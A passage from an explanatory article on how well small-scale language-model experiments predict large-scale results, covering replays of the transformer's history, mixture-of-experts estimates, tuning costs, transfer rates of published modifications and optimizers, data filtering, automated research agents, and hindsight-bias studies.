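Gundlach and colleagues also measured later improvements one at a time, in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Rotary position embedding gave a gain of a factor of 1.44, and the SwiGLU function inside each layer gave 1.17. The largest gain, 1.87, came from normalizing the numbers before each main step of a layer instead of after it. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 per cent.

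If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one. The fitted curves show a gain of only 1.33 times, but comparing individual training runs directly gives 2.7, so the measurement is uncertain by a factor of two. For the whole change from LSTM to modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, while the measured gain is 7.9.

The researchers suggest this is because removing one component from a modern transformer may do more harm than that component did good when researchers first added it to an older model. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine would probably run far worse than a Model T, because the other parts don't fit the engine. Replays that remove one winner at a time from today's best design therefore tend to overstate how much the winner originally helped. But the effect isn't universal, as the three methods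 that Foley and colleagues combined gained slightly more together than their separate gains predict.

### How two changes became most of the total

The paper set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 at 2023 levels of compute. It has three parts:

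352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The 352 is the transformer's extrapolated advantage over the LSTM, assuming developers chose model sizes by the advice of the time. The 3.7 comes from correcting that advice. The remaining 2.6 comes from smaller architectural improvements and a factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

The correction concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and his co-authors recommended putting most of it into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was true and calculated how much compute the older advice wastes, rather than training models to measure it. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.07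 times at 1e18 FLOP, 1.2 times at 1e20, 3.4 times at 1e22 and 18 times at 1e24.

This change would have been much harder to discover with small runs than the transformer would have been. At 1e18 FLOP the two recipes differ by 7 per cent in compute, or less than 1 per cent in loss, so slightly better tuning of one could easily hide the difference. Later studies traced the mistake in the 2020 advice partly to the small models used in the experiments, and partly to a fixed warm-up period for the learning rate and to leaving some parameters out of the count. Nobody knows how many developers followed that advice exactly, so the historical gain may have been smaller than 3.7.

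Together, the change to the transformer and the correction account for 88 per cent of the total, but only on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply become shares that add up. Without the other improvements, the total would fall from 3,360 to about 1,300, so they could still have cut the compute needed for training by more than half.

The total depends mostly on the difference between the two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the measured losses at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept the coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but the altered curves no longer matched the measured losses. The total is this sensitive because a small error in slope grows over a long extrapolation. Judging by the 3.7, "2023 levels" means around 1e22 FLOP,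 about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, has a higher headline figure of 21,400, mainly because it extends the curves to 2025 instead of 2023. Its figure for 2023 was 6,930. The later drop to 3,360 probably comes from the new fits, for which the team trained larger LSTMs. According to Forethought, holding compute at 1e18 FLOP would have reduced the 21,400 to 155. A laboratory that never trained anything bigger would thus have missed most of the historical gain, although it would still have seen a very large improvement.

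The same arithmetic can show progress even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year, each time with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, according to the first version of the paper, but its efficiency relative to the previous year's transformer doesn't grow.

### Mixture of experts: 2, 7 or 20

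Neither team replayed mixture of experts in small models. Gundlach and colleagues explain that routing tokens and balancing the load among experts are hard to get right at that size. They instead used published comparisons to estimate a gain of at most 2, which they treated as independent of scale.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study from the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained over 300 models and tuned the learning rate and batch size in runs of 3e17 to 3e20 FLOP. The gain over a dense model grew as the share of experts active for each token fell and as compute increased, following a power law in both cases. Experts of intermediate size gave the best results.

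They predicted from these fits that a design with 3.1 per cent of its experts active would have a gain of more than 7 at 1e22 FLOP. They then trained such a model, with 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on a trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the runs took 5e21 and 3.7e22 FLOP. The sparse model ended with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's view, because the researchers extrapolated a scale-dependent gain from smaller runs and then confirmed it. But the test could show only that the gain was at least 7.2, the ratio of the two models' active parameters, and not its exact value.

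| Estimated gain | Given by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | Gundlach and colleagues | Published comparisons, mostly of older designs |
| 7 | Foley and colleagues | Training speed of a Switch Transformer and a dense model with equal compute per token |
| 11 | Foley and colleagues | Chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 |
| More than 7 at 1e22 FLOP | Tian and colleagues | Fitted law, then a pair of large runs |
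| 20 at 1e20 FLOP | Forethought, citing *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* | Fitted law |

The estimate of 11 is the weakest, because DeepSeek-V3 differs from Llama in many ways besides its experts. The two fitted laws differ by more than they appear to in the table. In both, the gain rises with compute, so the law that gives 20 at 1e20 FLOP must give more than 20 at 1e22 FLOP, where the other gives about 7.

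Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the innovation. The estimate of 2 is based on designs with fewer and larger experts than those of 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues say that the newer recipes fall outside the period they studied. Replacing the 2 with a gain of 7 would raise their total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97 per cent of it on the logarithmic scale. This would mix a 2025 design into an account of progress up to 2023, but it shows how much the total depends on an input the team did not measure.

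Mixture of experts also requires more memory, which a count of operations doesn't measure. The sparse model in the Ant Group test has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one it matched, and a chip has to store all of them.

### How much tuning a small model needs

All these replays depend on researchers being able to tune small models well enough to compare them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University measured how much tuning that takes. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and chose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and warm-up period at random from wide ranges. They fitted scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked those laws on the larger ones.

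With 4 trials per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one, and with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. Only with 256 trials did the small models predict the large ones accurately. Other choices that researchers often argue about, such as which parameters to count, made little difference. Running too few trials may explain why many people have concluded that scaling laws don't hold in models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

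Small models were harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. Four random trials thus have a 73 per cent chance of finding such a setting for the larger model but only 28 per cent for the smaller, which needs sixteen trials to reach the same chance.

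Lourie and colleagues describe the difficulty by an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, the number of independent directions in which a change of settings really affects the loss. After M random trials, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as

M^(−2/γ)

Halving that distance takes four times as many trials if γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

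Each run used 32 tokens per parameter, about 50 per cent more than the Chinchilla recommendation of around 20. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with p parameters therefore takes

6 · p · 32p = 192 · p²

operations, or about 3.4e15 FLOP for the smallest size. Running 256 trials there takes less than 1e18 FLOP. But a scaling law needs several sizes, and 256 trials at each of the four fitting sizes come to 7.4e19 FLOP. That is for one method, and a comparison needs two. The screening model assumed a small test of 1e19 FLOP with a 10 per cent rate of false passes. By this evidence, a small test reliable enough for extrapolation can take over ten times as much.

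### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues then used their approach to replay an old dispute about where a transformer should normalize its numbers. The original transformer did this after each main step of a layer ("post-norm"). In 2018 two researchers moved the normalization before the step ("pre-norm"), which made training more stable. An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. The question stayed open until 2020, when a theoretical analysis explained why pre-norm trains more easily.

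The team trained models of three sizes, fitted a scaling law for each design to the two smaller sizes, and checked it on the largest. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size because good settings were rarer, and they did not become much more common as the models grew. Its scaling law also fitted less well. On a few question-answering tasks, models of either design with the same loss had similar scores, so it was fair to compare the designs by loss alone. Pre-norm scaled better within the range of sizes tested.

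Beyond that range, which design does better depends on the assumed floors of the two curves. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when the researchers fitted a separate floor for each design, but not when they gave both the same floor.

As compute grows, every term of a scaling law except the floor shrinks towards zero, so the curve with the lower floor eventually has the lower loss. The floor is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it. Lourie and colleagues estimated one design's scaling law several times, each time from an independent sample of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

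A shared floor is a reasonable assumption, but small runs can't test it. Gundlach and colleagues use one floor for both LSTMs and transformers, and describe it as a property of the text, the part that no model could predict. On that view, two designs trained on the same data must have the same floor. But a design can also level off early because of its own limits.

### What the replay cost

| Parameters | FLOP per run | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Total FLOP |
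|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.4e15 | 511 | 128 | 2.2e18 |
| 34 million | 2.2e17 | 512 | 128 | 1.4e20 |
| 134 million | 3.5e18 | 128 | 128 | 8.9e20 |

The total is about 1.0e21 FLOP, excluding the extra steps in which the researchers lowered the learning rate to get a final result. They did this from eight points in each run, each time adding a quarter of the steps completed by that point. If they did so for every run, including these steps brings the total to about 2.2e21 FLOP.

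The big transformer, the model that used the most compute in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), took 2.3e19 FLOP. The replay took 45 to 95 times as much. Even if all the models in that paper together took 1e20 FLOP, more than twice Barnett's estimate, the replay took at least ten times as much. A single replay run at the largest size used about as much compute as the base transformer. On the 2017 team's eight-chip machine, the whole replay would have taken at least five months.

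That is still a modest amount of compute by current standards, equal to about five runs of a billion-parameter model. Lourie and colleagues used small models, but so many of them that validation took well over the whole published compute for the transformer, even though the change only moves one operation to a different place in each layer.

The runs at the two smaller sizes used only 1.4e20 FLOP, and the rest went to runs at the size used to check the extrapolation. A team confident in the method could have skipped that check, but it might not have noticed if the fitted curves were wrong.

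### Replaying a question whose answer is known

In 2026 everyone in the field knew that pre-norm had won, and Lourie and colleagues were open about this. That knowledge is more likely to have affected their interpretation than their tuning, which was generous to post-norm, with four times as many trials at the two smaller sizes. Curves fitted with separate floors and with a shared floor extrapolated about equally well to the held-out size, but led to opposite conclusions about very large models. The researchers sensibly chose pre-norm based on all the evidence, including how hard post-norm was to tune. But a researcher in 2019 who had just read that post-norm was better for translation with plentiful data could have looked at the same curves and decided that post-norm was the better choice for large models.

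Lourie and colleagues also relied on hindsight for the rest of the model. They used the Llama design, with rotary position embedding, SwiGLU and a newer form of normalization. Its developers chose these parts over several years in which pre-norm was standard, and researchers in 2018 had none of them. If components suit the designs they were developed with, as the Model T comparison suggests, post-norm may have been at a disadvantage it didn't have in 2018. The replay also used later knowledge of how to fit scaling laws and how many trials that takes.

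The study shows that runs of up to 134 million parameters contain enough information to support the right answer. It is harder to say whether they would have led people to that answer in 2018. A stronger test would set the rule for choosing a winner beforehand, including what to assume about the floor, and apply it to questions that are still open. It would also have to include ideas that later failed, because one correct result on a known winner doesn't show how often the method would pick a loser.

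## Following whole pools of ideas to larger scale

To find out how often promising small-scale results fail at larger scale, researchers have to choose a pool of ideas and report what happened to all of them. Several teams have done this since 2021, mostly with published improvements, so nearly every idea in these pools had already worked at least once for its inventors.

### Published improvements, tested again

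Three years after the transformer appeared, most people still used a design close to the original, although researchers had proposed dozens of changes. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They trained 51 variants in one Google codebase, many of them versions of the same idea, and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Each model trained on about 34 billion tokens, and training the baseline took somewhere between 2e19 and 5e19 FLOP.

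Fifteen variants ended with a lower loss than the baseline, eight of them by more than 0.02. Five of the eight were gated linear units, the family that SwiGLU belongs to. The other three, including two forms of mixture of experts, added many parameters but used only a few of them for each token. Several of the successful ideas had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that implementation details matter. The team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check for mistakes. Six replied, and all six said the new versions were correct.

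The team kept the training settings fixed, apart from a different optimizer for two of the ideas. This could have put the new designs at a disadvantage, so the team also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and had performed disappointingly. Only two improved on the first attempt. The best lowered the loss measured early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the baseline's 2.182. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't need special tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, a few of the ideas would have happened to work well with the fixed settings. But those settings came from T5, a model with almost the same design as the baseline, so they were more likely to suit the baseline than the new designs.

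Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas. By then gated units were part of the baseline, a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. Each run used 23 billion tokens and about 1.7e20 FLOP. They count 20 modifications, but one is the baseline, so the pool has 19. The team again gave every method the same training settings, and judged the models by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

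They also trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, seven were too close to the baseline to distinguish from chance, and six did worse. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues tightened the threshold to allow for this, two improvements remained. Softpick, which gives exactly zero attention to tokens of below-average importance, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which mixes pre-norm and post-norm, gained 0.7.

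Even this may be generous, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. Allowing for that, about one in nine useless changes would differ from the baseline by as much as HybridNorm did. Softpick has better support, since the team trained it three times too.

Judging methods by benchmarks rather than loss made some of the failures clearer. One method replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler one, the sigmoid. Its loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. A laboratory that screened ideas by loss alone could have kept it for a larger test.

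### Rankings that change with size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of about ten designs, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. All the models used the same optimizer and number of steps. The table gives the loss for six of the designs. The standard transformer has 16 million parameters at its smallest size and 2.9 billion at its largest.

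| Design | Smallest | Base | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | Not given |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, started slightly ahead of the standard transformer but fell behind as it grew. The Performer, which approximates attention using less compute, was worse at every size and gained less from scaling. The standard transformer was rarely the best at any one size, but it improved the most reliably as size increased.

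The last column is less reliable than it looks. Tay and colleagues warn that they configured the largest Switch Transformer badly, so its poor result is weak evidence about mixture of experts. The table also seems to show that gated linear units stop helping at 2.9 billion parameters, yet developers have since used them in most leading models, including much larger ones. A single run at the larger size can also lead researchers to reject a good idea.

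Zhao and colleagues retested 12 of their 19 changes in a 3-billion-parameter model. Of the six that had beaten the baseline by more than two standard deviations, five still helped. With the sixth, HybridNorm, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts, apparently because of the post-norm half of the design. HybridNorm was one of the two improvements that had passed the stricter test, but it couldn't be used in a slightly larger model, at least with the shared settings.

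Seven changes still helped at 3 billion parameters, but their order changed a good deal. Softpick dropped from first place to sixth, and the new leader was a combination whose gain in the smaller model had been too small to distinguish from chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they could use the smaller model to predict whether a change would help, but not which change would help most.

The average gain of these seven rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points, which is surprising if gains normally shrink. But the team measured all seven against one run of the 3-billion-parameter baseline, and if that run performed worse than usual by chance, all seven measured gains are too large. The increase in scale was also small, since the larger runs used the same number of tokens and only about 2.5 times as much compute.

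### Undertuned baselines

Inventors of new optimizers often report that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these methods in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast when AdamW was also well tuned.

Many of the earlier papers had used settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 for their AdamW baseline. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate, a model with about 100 million parameters trained nearly twice as fast. An inventor who tuned the new method but not the baseline could therefore have reported a nearly twofold speed-up for an optimizer no better than AdamW. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

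Comparing optimizers at the same settings isn't fair either, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, though the two work in similar ways. The two studies of transformer changes fixed the settings for every idea, so they probably missed some real gains. Papers that tune only their own method can overstate its gains.

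To avoid both, Wen and colleagues varied one setting at a time for each optimizer, keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, using models with up to about 500 million parameters. For six larger combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the settings from a fitted curve. In a check on AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from a full search.

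Some of the other errors they found were harder to spot. The code behind one well-known optimizer, Sophia, hadn't fully shuffled the training data, and this lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage in models below 500 million parameters. Comparing two runs before training ended could also give the wrong ranking, because the loss curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell.

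Seven of the ten methods beat AdamW in the models with up to 520 million parameters, so most of the inventors had found a real improvement but greatly overestimated how large it was.

### Gains that shrink

The speed-ups also fell as models grew. The best methods, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW with 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast with 1.2 billion. The larger models trained with Muon did no better on benchmarks, averaging 67.0 per cent against 67.2 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues extended their curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW if both trained on the standard Chinchilla amount of data.

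That forecast is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's estimate that Muon needs about half of AdamW's compute. Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 with a modified Muon, but a successful run doesn't settle the question without an equally large AdamW run for comparison. The amount of training data also matters. In the smaller models, the advantage of Muon and similar methods grew with the amount of data, and Soap overtook Muon when there was a lot of it. Another team's careful benchmark, published at about the same time, used models of almost the same size but ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mainly because that team trained on much smaller batches of text.

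### A gain that reverses

The clearest reversal involves training data and comes from the paper that Forethought cited, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Developers usually take text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and filter out most of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested five filters that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They drew random samples from the archive, trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and tuned the length of training and the weight decay.

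On a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. It eventually beat all five filters in models with at least 330 million parameters, but in the 15-million-parameter model it looked unlikely ever to match four of them.

Filtering improves the quality of the training text but leaves less of it. A model trained with plenty of compute soon has to repeat the filtered text, while the unfiltered pool still contains text it hasn't seen. Mohri and colleagues add that a large model has enough capacity to keep junk separate from useful patterns, whereas in a small model the two interfere. They tested this by adding web pages with their words shuffled into random order. The smallest model did worse with these pages, but after enough training a 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without.

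When filtering stops helping depends on how much text there is. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat text selected by a standard filter called RefinedWeb, and about ten passes over the largest sample, which had 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues predict a crossover near 1e30 FLOP for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens. A rough check gives a similar figure. The ten passes took 6e20 FLOP by the six-operations rule, and if the model grows in proportion to the text, compute grows with the square of the amount of text. The full archive is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, so it would need about 3.5e29 FLOP.

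That is several hundred times the compute of today's largest training runs, so the forecast is a long extrapolation. For now, a developer with the whole archive to choose from should still filter. In a small experiment, filtering gives better results if researchers shrink the model but keep an ample supply of text, and worse results if they also shrink the supply and make many passes over it. They have to decide which setup better resembles the large run they are planning.

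Changes to the data are also harder to judge than changes to a model's design. Lourie and colleagues warn that two models with the same loss may differ in ability if they were trained on different text, and they limit their advice on small experiments to changes in the model. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three other collections of text and ran some standard benchmarks, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

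### Gains that overlap

A change can pass a fair test at full size and still add little, because another change already does the same job. Zhao and colleagues' results include an example with two changes: QK-Norm, which keeps the numbers that attention compares within a steady range, and selective attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens. In the smaller model, these changes added 0.5 and 0.4 points separately but only 0.2 together. In the larger one, they added 1.4 and 1.1 separately and 1.2 together. These are mostly single runs, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but in both models the combined gain was well below the sum of the separate gains.

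Similarly, in the optimizer study, Muon still beat AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters but no longer clearly beat NAdamW, a 2016 variant of AdamW that accounts for where the current update is heading. Muon uses the same technique. A laboratory that already used NAdamW would have had little reason to switch to Muon.

Because their effects overlap, real improvements can also produce much less together than the sum of their separate gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined the modern parts of a transformer. Separate tests would not reveal this shortfall, however much compute they used. Researchers have to test each new idea against a baseline that contains everything they have already adopted, and repeat some tests when the baseline changes.

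### Searches that record every trial

Published ideas have already passed their inventors' own tests, but an automated search can record everything it tries, including the failures. Fortune (2026) reported in March on Karpathy's autoresearch program, in which an AI agent edits the training code for a small language model, runs a short experiment and keeps the change if it helps. The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days, of which about 20 (3 per cent) produced improvements.

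Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. According to a blog post, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent had worked on a model with 12 layers and the larger one had 24. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11 per cent. The post says that all the improvements transferred, but the 11 per cent saving doesn't show that, because 15 helpful changes and five slightly harmful ones could have produced the same result. On average each change sped up training by only about 0.6 per cent, which is hard to measure separately. After 700 comparisons, some of the changes probably looked good by luck.

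Garry's List gives a different count in a second-hand account of a search on the same code, nanochat. It reports that 29 changes were kept after 276 experiments, or about 10 per cent. If this was an earlier stage of the same search, Karpathy must have dropped some of those 29 before arriving at about 20.

The problems the agent found are fairly ordinary. They include poor values for AdamW's settings, an attention range that was too narrow, and parameters that lacked regularization, a mild pull towards zero. Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully by hand, but the baseline was still undertuned, and the agent was in effect repairing it. Anyone who had compared a new optimizer with nanochat a week earlier might have credited the new method with gains that came from some of these repairs.

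Settings don't always carry over to larger models, even within the same project. According to nanochat's documentation on Mintlify, a batch size of half a million tokens was right for a model with 12 layers but too small for one with 26. Doubling it for the larger model cut training time by 5.2 per cent, nearly half of what the agent's 20 changes saved together.

Another agent, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), had more trouble of this kind when it moved from an image model with 5.8 million parameters to one with 22 million. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the smaller model but raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. The effect of softening the training labels reversed in the same way. The agent didn't notice that its earlier conclusions needed checking until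 a person told it to look again. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size may not have caused the reversals.

The agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), which also used nanochat, mostly combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer was. Small adjustments may well transfer to larger scale more often than new designs do, so the success of Karpathy's 20 changes is weak evidence that bolder ideas would transfer.

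### How many small successes last

About 30 per cent of published improvements to the transformer helped when somebody else tested them fairly at a similar size (15 of 51 in 2021 and 6 of 19 in 2026). The share falls to between 10 and 16 per cent if we count only the eight clear gains in 2021 and the two that passed the stricter test in 2026. Optimizers did better, with seven of ten helping, though none achieved a claimed doubling.

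The other rate is the share of these confirmed gains that remain when the model grows.

| Study | Increase in compute | Ahead at the smaller size | Still ahead at the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 times | 6 | 5 |
| Wen and colleagues | About 85 times | 3 of those that reached the largest size | 3, with most of the gain gone |
| Tay and colleagues, designs in the table above | About 50 times | 4 | 1, or 3 if the comparison stops at the "large" size |

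Across the three studies, 9 to 11 of 13 gains lasted, or 70 to 85 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the sample is tiny and the studies differ in almost every respect. Most published changes to the transformer fail before anyone makes the model larger, and multiplying the two rates suggests that between 1 in 14 and 1 in 4 would still help after a moderate increase in scale.

We can infer little about frontier runs from the estimate. The most compute-intensive run in the optimizer study took about 1.4e21 FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than the largest runs of 2026. A gain that shrinks from 1.4 to 1.1 when compute grows 85-fold could easily disappear over that much larger gap, and a gain that grows with compute could become very important.

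The success rate among published ideas is too high for a laboratory screening its own raw ideas, because inventors rarely publish their failures. Karpathy's 3 per cent is closer to what such a laboratory should expect from a first test, though that rate depends on how well tuned the code already is. The screening model has a similar gap between the share of winners among all ideas and the share among those that pass the small test.

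Other choices lower the rate. Fixed settings penalise any method that needs its own tuning. A team that rebuilds someone else's idea may also leave part of it out. Zhao and colleagues say they implemented only part of hyper-connections, a method for linking layers, because their code didn't allow the full version. The method's inventors had reported success in a much larger model. Laboratories also probably keep some of their best ideas to themselves, so these never enter a public pool.

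The best ideas also leave the pool once everyone uses them. Gated linear units counted as a success in 2021, but by 2026 they were part of the baseline, so they no longer counted. Each new study therefore tests the ideas left after developers have adopted the clearest winners, and its success rate would tend to fall even if researchers invented good ideas as often as before.

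## Experiments on hindsight and on predicting research results

The teams that followed whole pools of ideas counted failures as well as successes, which removes survivor selection, a distortion in the sample. It doesn't remove hindsight bias, which affects the judge. Someone who has all the records but knows which idea won will still tend to think the winner stood out more than it did. Hiding the outcome from the judge, in turn, doesn't correct for failures missing from the sample.

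Leaving out failures may be a much bigger problem than hindsight. In the screening model, 7.5 per cent of the ideas that passed a small test were winners, but a history of winners alone would put the figure at 100 per cent. In the best-known experiment on hindsight, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it, which would raise 7.5 per cent to about 14. The comparison is crude because the experiment used students reading about wars and riots.

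### Learning how a war ended

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He asked them for the probability of each of four outcomes. Some students saw only the account, while others also read a sentence naming one of the four as the actual outcome. Fischhoff chose that sentence at random, so it was false for three of the four groups that read one.

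Students who saw only the account gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who also read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds rose most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. Only about 2 per cent of the students who learned an outcome called it certain.

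The students also rated how much each fact in the account mattered, on a seven-point scale. Students who read that the British won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. Similarly, a person who knows that transformers won may remember the early results that pointed to them and overlook equally good results for their rivals.

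Raising a probability after learning an outcome isn't always a mistake, since the outcome may be evidence about how likely such events are. So Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points too high. Another group guessed the answers of students who hadn't been told the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Anyone who says what the 2017 transformer team could have foreseen is also guessing the judgments of people who didn't know the outcome.

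Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists three on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of those who don't. The other two attempts failed. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Its pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12, which lowers the 73 per cent to 55. The bias probably exists, but its size depends a good deal on the task and the people.

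### Results that seem obvious once told

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested hindsight bias about research results. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all participants read how some experiments worked. One group also saw the results, while the other considered the same results as hypothetical. Those who saw the results found them less surprising and thought they were more likely to be repeated if the experiment were run again. Asking them to explain how the experiment could have gone the other way reduced the bias but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues repeated this study too, with 608 people, and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

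The judgment about repeats affects validation because a team that finds its small-scale result unsurprising will see less need to repeat the experiment or try it in a larger model.

Munnich and colleagues found much less bias in their own two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Knowing the results of four psychology studies had no consistent effect on participants' surprise or on their confidence that a repeat would give the same results. But every participant first had to explain how the study could have come out differently, and the researchers suspect this exercise removed the bias.

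They also describe a 1995 study by Wong, in which people read about research on teaching. Some were given the true result and others its opposite, with or without an explanation. The explanations made the results seem more obvious. Machine learning papers nearly always explain why a method works, and researchers usually write the explanation after seeing the result.

### Was the invention obvious?

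Patent cases raise almost the same question as the dispute over small experiments. An American patent is invalid if someone with ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention obvious when the inventor applied. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how knowing the inventor's solution affects the way people acting as jurors judge obviousness. It distorted their decisions far more than he had anticipated, and more than hindsight distorts other legal judgments. Instructions that explicitly warned jurors about hindsight did not help, and neither did the indirect evidence about obviousness that courts allow, such as a product's commercial success.

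The courts have also argued over a distinction close to the one between discovery and validation. Mandel recounts in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that the federal appeals court for patents used to treat an idea that was "obvious to try" as an obvious invention only if a skilled person would also have reasonably expected it to work. In 2007 the Supreme Court relaxed this requirement, ruling that being obvious to try could itself be a sign of obviousness. Under the older rule, a network built almost entirely on attention could have been obvious to try in 2017 and still a non-obvious invention, because nobody had good reason to expect it to beat the best translation systems.

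### Do experts do better?

Fischhoff picked events that his students wouldn't recognise. Machine learning researchers judging the transformer know the subject well, so we can't assume the 10.8 points apply to them. Their knowledge might help them remember how uncertain the outcome was, but it might also help them build a more convincing story about why the transformer had to succeed.

In a later essay, *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff reports that people who study the past professionally make these errors, as lay people do. Other psychologists have found hindsight bias in medical diagnosis. Mandel's 2016 study of real decisions by the patent office and the courts found some possible evidence that technically trained people are slightly less prone to the bias. Decision-makers in similar positions also disagreed with one another strikingly often, which makes it hard to say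 who was right.

Unlike historians of the Gurkha war, experts can run the experiment again. But new runs don't make anyone forget what they have since learned, as the replay of the normalization dispute showed when the same curves supported either answer.

### An imaginary route to the transformer

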